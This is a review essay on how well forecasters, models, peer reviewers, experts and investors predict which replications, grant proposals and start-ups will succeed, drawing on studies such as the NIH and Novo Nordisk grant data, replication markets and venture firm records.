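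| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top- and bottom-rated fifths (percentage points) | 4 | 45 | 32 |

The table uses each team's best set of forecasts. That explains why the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* says that "nearly all" models beat the benchmark in the second round, while the Center for Open Science says that every team did. The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. By the second round, teams had the first round's results to train on, and some teams were new. The median was still well below the 0.76 for human forecasters in SCORE, but those forecasters judged different claims.

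In the third round, the models still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but their probabilities were less accurate. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams expected too many claims to replicate because more had done so in the earlier rounds. That can explain only a small part of the decline, because raising every forecast by 8 percentage points above its calibrated level adds 0.08², or about 0.006, to the Brier score.

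Larger errors on particular claims worsen a score much more, like the 30-point overestimates that added 0.09 to Cole's. The claims that models rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. They also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and the models may have learned patterns that applied only to SCORE. Luck could also have played a part, since the top fifth of 41 claims is only about eight. The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but it did not appear to have been published by early December.

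A funder using these models only to rank claims would have lost less than the third-round Brier scores suggest. But the Center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a workable way to evaluate research.

### Who is good at it

These studies give little sign that expertise makes someone better at predicting replications. Marcoci and colleagues compared 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, with 88 undergraduates. Both groups judged claims from 100 preprints about COVID-19, of which 29 later had high-powered replications. After discussion, the undergraduates classified 69% of claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%. The two groups did about equally well on a finer measure based on how far each estimate was from the outcome.

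People with no training in the field can do better than chance. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a psychology PhD whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the pooled surveys, although the two groups judged different sets of findings.

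Eminent scientists can also predict replications badly. Marcoci and colleagues cite a study of forecasts about five cancer experiments on mice, none of which replicated. The forecasters had published an average of about 90 papers each, but only 30% of their predictions about statistical significance were correct.

Marcoci and colleagues also looked for individual characteristics that correlated with accuracy. Knowledge of statistics, experience with research on research and familiarity with replication made no reliable difference. But this was a weak test, because each participant made only about three initial judgments (606 in total, covering 29 claims). If skill accounts for 2% of the variation in scores on a single question, as in the earlier example, it accounts for only about 6% over three questions, so even a large difference in skill would be hard to detect.

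There are some hints that individual skill matters. For the same COVID-19 claims, a team from Replication Markets chose five forecasters by using other participants' answers in place of the unknown outcomes. The five forecasters' average was correct for 76% of the claims, compared with 72% for everyone, a difference of only one claim. Gordon and colleagues gave more weight to people whose probabilities varied more across findings, on the theory that they were better at telling findings apart. This reduced the average error from 0.42 to 0.41.

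None of these studies chose people for their record of forecasting other subjects, so they can't show whether superforecasters would beat ordinary researchers. They therefore support the first transfer claim only indirectly. People can predict replications better than chance, even if they aren't specialists, but nobody has shown that a good record of forecasting elections or wars helps.

### Judging a finding and judging a plan

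Predicting a replication is easier than judging a proposal, mainly because someone has already done the study. The forecaster can see the result, the sample size and the p-value, and these seem to provide much of the accuracy. For the COVID-19 claims, Replication Markets set its starting prices using p-values alone. Those prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the claims. After trading, the figure was 69%. The drop amounts to only two of the 29 claims, but trading didn't add much accuracy.

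Viganola and colleagues ran markets on 22 new hypotheses about what makes groups innovate, which another team was going to test in an online game. Like grant proposals, these hypotheses had no original p-value, which Viganola and colleagues point out made forecasting harder. The average price was 58%, but the experiment supported only 6 of the hypotheses. The market was on the right side of 50% for 11 of the 22, while predicting that all of them would fail would have been right for 16. Traders were better at ranking the hypotheses than at estimating their probabilities. The published prices give an AUC of about 0.70, although with only six successes that could be luck.

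Replications also make it much easier to check forecasters' skill. When about half of the claims succeed, 37 replications produce roughly 18 successes. If only 2% of grants become great successes, a funder would have to follow about 900 grants to see as many. Replication results usually arrive within a year or two, and a fixed rule determines whether each replication succeeded.

The same ranking ability would still be valuable for choosing among proposals that are each unlikely to succeed, but nobody has shown that forecasters can reach an AUC of 0.76 on proposals.

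Replicability is also different from value. A trivial finding that replicates counts as much in these studies as an important one. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou wrote in *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (Social Science Space, 2020) that many of the striking effects that failed to replicate had seemed implausible to both scientists and the public. Scepticism about surprising claims therefore helps people predict replications, but a funder who applied it to proposals might reject the few that would have mattered most. Forecasts of replicability are better suited to choosing which published findings to check, and *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used them for this purpose.

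In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, teams will use computational models to predict the results of randomised trials in social science from the plans researchers wrote beforehand. The fund offers $500,000 in prizes for the pilot round and more than $1 million for later ones. All the forecasts will come from models, so the contest won't show whether human forecasters can do the same.

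## How well peer reviewers predict the success of proposals

Research funders already use peer reviewers to predict which projects will succeed. These scientists read and score the proposals, and the funder pays for those with the best scores. Good forecasters would be worth recruiting only if they could predict success better than the reviewers or improve the reviewers' predictions. Unlike traders in a replication market, reviewers have no finished study to look at.

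### How far reviewers agree

Researchers can measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much independent reviewers of the same proposal agree, without waiting years for outcomes. In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment on peer review at the US National Science Foundation. They sent 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) to new reviewers. The Coles concluded that a second, equally qualified group of reviewers would reverse perhaps 25% to 30% of the foundation's decisions.

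Since half of these proposals had won funding, tossing a coin would have reversed 50% of the decisions. If both groups' average scores follow bell curves, a reversal rate of 25–30% implies that the scores have a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. That is respectable, but the groups would agree on a smaller share of awards if money were scarcer. With a correlation of 0.65 and enough money for only the top 10%, the second group would reject more than half of the first group's choices.

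Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found much less agreement. They asked 43 reviewers to assess the same group of 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, following the agency's procedure. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome of a review depended more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

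However, this was an unusually hard test. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had funded all of these applications, some immediately and others after revision. Reviewers therefore had to tell excellent proposals from good ones.

Discussion among reviewers does not necessarily make their scores more reliable. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Members of each panel had converged on a view that other panels didn't share, so a funder who saw only one panel's final scores would have thought them far more reliable than they were.

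Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because two reviewers can give a poor application quite different scores and still both reject it, while a small difference near the top can put them on opposite sides of the funding line.

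### How disagreement limits accuracy

Low agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict anything. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting with a data set of 134,991. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

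Averaging several reviews makes scores more reliable. If a single review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The correlation between the average score and any outcome can't exceed √R, because the part of the score that doesn't reflect the reviewers' shared opinion is noise. If that shared opinion correlates with a project's value at q, the average score correlates with the value at q√R. The table uses ρ = 0.23, the figure for the Research Council of Norway, and assumes q is 0.5. Its last column applies the earlier selection formula, with s = 2 and funding for the top 10%.

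| Reviewers | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with outcomes | Correlation if q = 0.5 | Average value of a grant, compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.4 times |

The second and third reviewers add more value than the next eight combined. The Norwegian funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application and would have needed 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". Adding reviewers doesn't raise q, because averaging can't remove errors that reviewers share.

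Hesselberg and colleagues found no easy way to make reviewers agree. Adjusting scores for how harsh each reviewer is would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement is about particular applications, so a funder can't remove it by correcting for how each reviewer uses the scale. Outside experts picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed with one another about 15% more than other reviewers did. They may have noticed more things worth arguing about, in which case some of the disagreement is informative.

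A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the applications are similar. Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers differed by the fewest points on the seven-point scale. Its scores were close together, which left little variation between applications for reviewers to agree on. The same effect probably explains part of Pier and colleagues' result.

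### Scores and results at the NIH

Even perfectly reliable scores could be wrong, so a funder also needs evidence of predictive validity, the correlation between scores and later outcomes. The largest study, *Big names or big ideas* by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), covers 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH converts panel scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best. Li and Agha compared each grant's percentile with the papers that acknowledged the grant, the citations those papers received, and related patents.

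Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, those with a percentile score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse had 20% fewer citations and 9% fewer publications. Panels could have achieved this just by favouring well-known scientists, so Li and Agha controlled for applicants' previous papers and grants, experience and institutions. With these controls, a score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The last result is the most encouraging for a funder hoping for rare successes.

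These controls suggest that reviewers learn something from applications beyond the applicant's record, though they may not need the full text to learn it. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes a Dutch competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text made no detectable difference to how panellists ranked the applicants.

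Fang, Bowen and Casadevall drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Their AUC for separating the more-cited half of grants from the less-cited half was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with the best percentile, zero, 17% produced no citations.

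But the average effect was no smaller in this analysis. Each percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points meant 96 fewer, about a third of the average of 291 in Li and Agha's full sample. The percentiles explain little of the variation because citations differ so much between grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full sample. Li and Agha emphasised average differences, while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores pick out individual successes. An agency making thousands of grants benefits from the average difference, even though percentiles are very poor predictors of how any one project will do.

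Fang and colleagues point out that timing may explain part of the relationship. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and more recent grants tended to have better percentiles because money was tighter. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. The AUC doesn't measure how far above the median a grant finishes, so it gives no extra weight to very highly cited papers, for which the scores were most informative.

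Both analyses are also affected by range restriction, because outcomes exist only for funded grants. Suppose that scores and outcomes have a correlation of r = 0.40 across all applicants and the funder pays for the top 15%. If both follow bell curves, the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals is only u = 0.44 times that of the whole pool. Their correlation with outcomes falls to

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) ≈ 0.19.

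The same scores explain 16% of the variation in outcomes across all proposals but less than 4% among the funded ones. Someone who studied only the funded proposals might call the reviewers nearly useless, even though they had done a decent job of choosing which to fund. The 1% reported by Fang and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Under the same assumptions, and with a funding cutoff at the 20th percentile, the correlation across all applicants would be about 0.19.

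That calculation assumes that scores and outcomes are related in the same way among rejected applications as among funded ones, which nobody can check without funding some rejected ones. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, and they did better than expected from their scores. But NIH staff had made special exceptions for these applications, presumably because they saw promise in them, so we can infer little from the results about ordinary rejected applications.

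*Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on scientific evaluation, concludes that peer review filters out weak submissions more reliably than it ranks strong ones. Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the best-rated grants and did not help screen out rarely cited papers. The two findings are compatible because most of the weak applications had already been rejected and were missing from Li and Agha's NIH data.

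### Experts at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

The NIH studies used a single score per application from the whole panel, so they can't show which reviewers were good at predicting success. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used the scores that individual reviewers gave before meeting, along with the reviewers' names. The data cover 16,636 evaluations by 72 reviewers of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mostly medical research, between 2012 and 2018.

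Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise separately for each pairing of a reviewer and a proposal. They used a language model to compare the proposal's title and summary with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's papers, and classed the most similar quarter of pairings as expert. One endocrinologist's papers had a similarity of 0.93 to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, but 0.41 to one on neurons in people with brain disorders.

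Researchers sorted reviewers' scores into fifths and followed the funded projects until the end of 2023. They counted publications, citations, citations adjusted for field, and mentions in the press, policy documents and social media. For reviewers as a whole, scores predicted these outcomes poorly. Each step down to a worse fifth went with about 11% fewer citations, but this difference was only weakly significant, and scores did not significantly predict the other three outcomes.

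Experts' scores predicted all four outcomes. An expert score that was one fifth worse was associated with about 46% fewer citations. (Franzoni and colleagues give 63%, but they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Non-experts' scores did not significantly predict any of the outcomes. The raw averages for funded proposals also show this contrast.

| Score before funding | Experts' evaluations | Average log citations | Non-experts' evaluations | Average log citations |
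|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 413 | 3.37 | 823 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 195 | 2.69 | 639 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.90 | 132 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.96 | 97 | 3.55 |
| 5 (worst) | 6 | 1.41 | 122 | 3.97 |

A difference of 0.7 on this scale is roughly a doubling, so proposals that experts scored in the top fifth typically received about twice as many citations as those in the second fifth. When non-experts did the scoring, the averages barely changed from the best scores to the worst.

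### Correcting for the missing outcomes

Simply comparing funded proposals can mislead, because a proposal funded despite poor scores probably has strengths that its scores didn't reflect. If those strengths also lead to more citations, the link between poor scores and fewer citations will look weaker than it is. Franzoni and colleagues dealt with this using the economist James Heckman's two-stage method.

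The first stage estimates each proposal's chance of funding from its score and other information, such as the size of the request. The second stage predicts the outcome from the score plus a correction term,

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the estimated chance of funding and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The term is 1.55 for a proposal that had a 15% chance and 0.20 for one that had a 90% chance. It is largest for the surprising winners, which are the proposals most likely to have hidden strengths.

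The method works best with a variable that affects funding but has no other connection with how the research turns out. Franzoni and colleagues chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications a month. They argue that a heavy workload makes scores noisier but can't change the quality of the research. However, workload mostly depends on how many people apply, and a popular call might attract a different kind of proposal. They controlled for each call's rejection rate, but this may not remove the whole problem. The advantage of expert reviewers also appeared in regressions without the correction, so it doesn't depend entirely on the assumption about workload.

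The foundation also did not assign reviewers at random, so experts may have received more proposals on mainstream topics, whose success is easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues included a separate baseline for each reviewer, which controls for lasting differences between reviewers, but not for differences between the proposals a reviewer reads as an expert and those the same reviewer reads as an outsider.

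### Do experts overrate their own field?

Experts gave slightly better scores than non-experts, and their scores had more influence on who got funded. To test whether the better scores were deserved, Franzoni and colleagues sorted the funded projects into fifths by outcome and measured how far each score was from the result. When experts gave a score in the best fifth, they missed by an average of 2.20 fifths on citations, compared with 1.97 for non-experts. Random outcomes would give an average miss of 2.0. When experts gave a score in the worst fifth, they missed by only 0.83, compared with 2.10 for non-experts. Franzoni and colleagues concluded that experts' low scores are accurate, but that experts who give high scores to proposals in their own area often overrate them.

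There is little evidence that experts are accurate when they advise against funding a proposal. Only 14 of their 682 scores for funded proposals were in the two worst fifths, and those proposals were unusual because they won funding against an expert's advice. The evidence of errors in top scores is more reliable, but it is harder to interpret because scores rank a proposal among all applicants, while outcomes rank it only among funded projects. A project could therefore belong in the top fifth of applicants and still finish in the bottom fifth of funded projects.

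This mismatch inflates the errors of experts and non-experts alike, so it doesn't explain why experts did worse. At every score level, proposals that experts reviewed had fewer citations than those that non-experts reviewed. Perhaps experts were too generous, or perhaps the foundation happened to have experts close to topics that produce fewer citations. It is less likely that experts favored risky, novel projects, because they showed no general preference for novelty.

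If the overrating is real, it would do little harm as long as the same expert ranked every proposal. But a committee usually has experts on only some of the proposals, so those that happen to match a member's speciality would beat equally good ones that don't, as with the physics and biology panels.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), however, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals at a research university, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Novo Nordisk data about how generously experts score nearby work, so a funder shouldn't assume that experts always favour their own field.

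The NIH data give more support to the idea that expertise improves prediction. The American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* summarises a 2017 study by Danielle Li, in which reviewers who worked in closely related fields and had cited the applicants seemed better at judging which projects were promising. According to Franzoni and colleagues, panels with such reviewers were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. This is nearly the opposite of the Novo Nordisk result.

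### Why expertise may matter more for proposals

Expertise in the relevant field seemed to matter at Novo Nordisk, which is surprising because it made little difference when people predicted experimental results or replications. This may be partly because people were judging different kinds of material. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters had to understand a short description of people pressing keys for money. A medical proposal may say that its method is the best way to attack a problem, and Franzoni and colleagues point out that only someone who knows both the method and the field can judge whether that is true.

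Studies also measure expertise in different ways, many of them by seniority, citations or broad discipline. General distinction did not help at Novo Nordisk either, where reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding but were no better at predicting outcomes. Reviewers seemed to predict better when they had worked on the same subject as the proposal.

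Experts may only be good at predicting what their colleagues will cite. Citations are a proxy for value, and specialists help produce them. An expert who shares a field's enthusiasms could predict its citations accurately without knowing which projects will matter to anyone outside it.

A randomised trial should show more clearly whether reviewers make better predictions about proposals close to their own work. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, set out a plan to recruit biomedical scientists who could each be matched with at least one proposal close to their work and one further away. Each scientist would be randomly given a close or a distant proposal and would predict outcomes such as publications, citations and mentions in policy. The plan was to collect at least 490 predictions, and ideally about twice as many.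 The trial would also test whether averaging predictions helps more with experts than with non-experts.

*Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes a trial that compares specialists with other scientists in the same broad field. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, and Franzoni and Stanaj invited people to forecast its results on the Social Science Prediction Platform. No results appeared to be public by early December. The trial will avoid the biggest weakness of the Novo Nordisk study, but it won't show how well a superforecaster with no biomedical training would do.

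### Carrying out ideas whatever their ratings

Another way to test reviewers is to carry out ideas without selecting them by score, which avoids range restriction. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier experiment, specialists in natural language processing had rated research ideas generated by a 2024 language model as more novel than ideas written by experts.

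Si and colleagues then randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

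A funder who relied on the original ratings would have favoured the model's ideas and gained nothing. The reviewers were apparently impressed by ideas whose weaknesses became clear only when someone tried them. Funders probably face the same problem, because most grant applicants have an incentive to make their ideas sound impressive.

The experiment provides more reliable evidence about the difference between the two groups of ideas than about any individual idea. With 43 projects, an estimated correlation between early and later scores would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. The projects were also small, and the later scores were reviewers' opinions, so some of the changes in individual ideas' scores must have been noise.

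None of these studies had reviewers and people with forecasting records assess the same proposals. Forecasters assessed proposals in Wu and Dworkin's pilot, but it was meant to demonstrate a method and did not compare them with a review panel. If forecasters' scores correlated with outcomes at 0.34 and reviewers' scores at 0.24, a fair comparison would need several hundred completed projects to detect the difference reliably. Short projects like those in Si and colleagues' experiment could provide outcomes within months, but they would be a poor test of who can spot a breakthrough that takes twenty years.

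## How well investors and judges pick founders

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, have much the same problem as research funders. They choose a few applicants from many, most of their choices fail, and a few successes make up for the rest. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average American venture firm considers 200 companies and invests in four. Investors also learn how much money each choice made or lost, usually within about ten years, so it should be possible to check whether they can recognise a good founder in advance.

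### What venture firms' scores predicted

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares the scores that partners at a successful venture firm gave companies when it first invested in them with the eventual returns. The correlation was only 0.1, with returns measured on a logarithmic scale. The firm had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. About 60% of its investments lost money, and 10% returned more than five times their cost. Among a group of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, the correlation between initial interest and success was below 0.1.

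Both figures cover only companies that received money, so they understate skill at picking companies, an effect called range restriction. If a firm funds the top 2% of companies by score, and scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 among funded companies corresponds to about 0.28 among all those considered. That would be a useful level of skill, but Kerr and colleagues couldn't check for it because they had no data on rejected companies.

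Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, tracked both the companies a venture firm funded and those it rejected. The firm, a small one in Chicago, gave them records of 8,815 deals it had considered between 2015 and 2021. It scored 366 of these companies after detailed analysis and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how much venture funding each company had raised by March 2024. The table covers companies in the Midwest, where the firm mainly invests.

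| | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Unsuccessful | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm's own first investment averaged only about $110,000, so it explains little of this difference. The firm seems to have kept the better companies at each stage, although the gap between the last two columns is not statistically significant for failures or for the $50 million mark.

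It is less clear that the firm gave the most weight to the right factors. Its staff rated each company's team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round. Team scores predicted whether a company would raise $1 million but not whether it would raise $10 million, while product scores predicted the larger amounts. Jang and Kaplan take this as a sign that venture capitalists give too much weight to the team, as Lyonnet and Stern also argue. The evidence that this firm did so is mixed. The companies it funded stood out most on team, but team scores no longer predicted which companies it would fund once Jang and Kaplan controlled for industry and timing.

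Money raised is also a proxy outcome that depends on other investors' opinions. It was related to returns at this firm, where the 13 investments that raised at least $25 million were worth an average of 6.1 times their cost by the end of 2022, compared with 2.5 times for the 63 that raised less than $10 million. But one company in the second group raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. It would count as a disappointment if judged by money raised, but its sale produced about a quarter of the portfolio's total return when every investment is weighted equally.

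### Picking, deal flow and help

An investor can have an excellent record without being good at picking. Suppose Ford chooses at random from a pool in which 10% of companies will succeed. Only 3% of the companies in Gray's pool will succeed, but Gray chooses well enough to double that rate. Ford still has the better record, 10% against 6%. If Ford's advice also raises each company's chances by half, Ford's success rate reaches 15%.

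Reputation can produce this kind of advantage, because founders with several offers may prefer an investor who backed a famous company. That reputation may have started with luck. If 5% of start-ups succeed and every investor picks 20 at random, about 26% of investors will have at least two successes. If those investors then attract better companies, they will keep outperforming and will seem skilled even though they are not. Managers who buy publicly traded shares can all buy the same ones, and they rarely stay ahead for long.

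*Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) tracks individual venture capitalists as they move between firms, and estimates that the partner is two to five times more important than the firm in explaining performance. This suggests that much of an investor's record is their own. But partners who change firms take their contacts, reputation and business experience with them, so the study can't separate skill at picking investments from these other advantages.

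The Chicago firm provides a better test because it described itself as a passive investor and rarely took board seats. The companies it scored and then turned down did much better than those it had screened out earlier. The firm invested in neither group, so its help after investment can't explain the difference, though its detailed questions may have been useful to the companies it scored. The companies it funded did better still. Jang and Kaplan accept that the firm's help could explain some of this last gap, and Sørensen's 2007 work on venture capital gives reason to expect such an effect. They think selection is the more likely explanation, partly because most of the scored companies that the firm rejected raised venture money elsewhere.

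A research funder might still want to hire someone whose name attracts better applicants, but attracting them has little to do with forecasting.

### Ratings that founders never saw

Ratings measure judgment more cleanly when they have almost no effect on the company. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, used such ratings from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's free mentoring service for entrepreneurs. When a venture joined, staff wrote a short summary in a standard format and sent it to all the active mentors, on average more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Without meeting the founders, each mentor decided whether to offer to work with them. Scott and colleagues measured the venture's perceived quality by the share of mentors who offered. Founders never learned this figure, and it made little difference to the help they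 got, because every venture started with two to four mentors.

Of the 652 ventures, 22.4% went on to earn regular revenue from sales. After controls for other venture characteristics, each standard deviation of mentor interest was associated with a 3.8 percentage point higher chance of doing so. That equals a correlation of about 0.09, nearly the same as at Kerr and colleagues' venture firm. Scott and colleagues nevertheless presented their result as evidence that experts can predict success, while Kerr and colleagues presented theirs as evidence of how hard it is. If someone backed the tenth of ventures that attracted the most interest, about 29% would reach regular sales instead of 22%. Range restriction doesn't explain the low correlation this time, since the service accepted nearly everyone, but the controls may have lowered it by accounting for some of what the mentors had noticed.

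Almost all the predictive power came from hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. In consumer web services, business software and consumer products, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that mentors could tell good ideas from bad. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 of these ventures and 251 experts and reports the same split. This is encouraging for research funders, because their applicants have more in common with a medical device company than with a shopping app. Mentors did best with ventures that grew out of academic research or had applied for patents or similar protection, which suggests that a technical idea gives an outsider something definite to assess.

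The MIT data also allow a rough comparison between specialists and a broader crowd. Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and mentors' interest predicted success only among those without doctorates. Scott and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is harmful. Few mentors had relevant expertise, so an average of the specialists' opinions was bound to be noisier. They suggest that the mentors' accuracy came from combining the views of a large, varied group, much as averaging improved forecasts of experiments.

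### An invention service and two competitions

The best results for human judges come from the Canadian Innovation Centre, which assessed inventors' ideas for a fee. Its analysts, usually engineers, spent five to seven hours on each idea. They rated 37 characteristics, such as technical feasibility and likely competition, and agreed on an overall grade at a group meeting. An A meant the inventor should develop the idea, and an E was strong advice to stop. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) used telephone surveys to find out whether the ideas ever went on sale.

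| Grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Share that went on sale | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share that went on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the earlier period, the grades had an AUC of 0.81, which is better than forecasters managed in the replication markets. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return also rose with the grade, from −29% for D to −13% for C and 26% for A or B. Inventors saw their grades, so some may have given up because of a D. Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found this effect to be fairly small.

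The figures in the table imply an AUC of only about 0.60 for the analysts' grades in the later period. Åstebro and Koehler describe the analysts as still accurate in these years, when 81% of their judgments were correct if A, B and C count as predictions of success, but predicting failure for every idea would have been correct about 91% of the time. The analysts gave an A, B or C to only 14 of the 40 ideas that sold, compared with 45 of 60 in the earlier period. They had begun to give a D to more than four-fifths of all ideas, which limited how well their grades could rank the ideas.

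Astebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, found that a rule based on counting an idea's good and bad characteristics matched 91.8% of the analysts' correct forecasts. It also predicted 86.0% of outcomes in later data, but if about 90% of those ideas failed, predicting that every idea would fail would have been more accurate. Still, using such a simple rule would cost much less than a day of an engineer's time.

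Judges did far worse in Nigeria's YouWiN!, the world's largest business plan competition. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) studies its first year, which attracted almost 24,000 applications and gave 1,200 winners nearly $50,000 each on average. Twenty trained judges, all familiar with local business, scored anonymised plans that averaged 13,000 words. The organisers chose 480 winners by score and picked the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists. This let McKenzie and Sansone compare scores with how firms later performed, both among firms that got money and among similar firms that didn't.

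Three years later, the judges' scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits in either group, even though the firms' results varied widely. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile of profits earned about 100 times as much as one at the 10th. All these firms had already passed an initial screening, so the judges might have predicted better in a pool that included weaker firms.

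McKenzie and Sansone then tried machine learning methods using 566 facts about each applicant. On average, these did no better than simple models using a few traits such as age, sex and ability. The best models found about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the 10% expected from picking a tenth of the firms at random. According to a World Bank blog post, a short test of abstract reasoning often did as well on its own as any of the models. Winning a grant was much more clearly tied to a firm's success than any of these predictors. About 94% of winners were running a business after three years, compared with 58% of the rest, and a separate analysis of the lottery confirmed that winning improved firms' survival and growth.

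Judges did better in a smaller competition in Ghana. Fafchamps and Woodruff (2016), in *Identifying Gazelles*, had 141 small-business owners present their plans to panels of three or four consultants and successful business owners. Over the next two years, the businesses that panels ranked higher grew faster. A survey measure of the owner's ability, which combined reasoning, numeracy, schooling and financial literacy, explained more of the variation in growth than the rankings did. But adding the rankings to this measure and other survey answers still improved the prediction. Higher-ranked owners were more likely to win management training, but the training had no detectable effect on growth, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Applicants' businesses were nine years old on average, and a business with a history is presumably easier to judge than one that hasn't started yet.

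### Does an investor's 20% mean 20%?

None of these studies asked investors or judges for explicit probabilities, so they provide very little evidence on investors' calibration. They also didn't ask people with proven forecasting records to answer questions about founders, so they don't directly test whether superforecasters would be good at picking founders.

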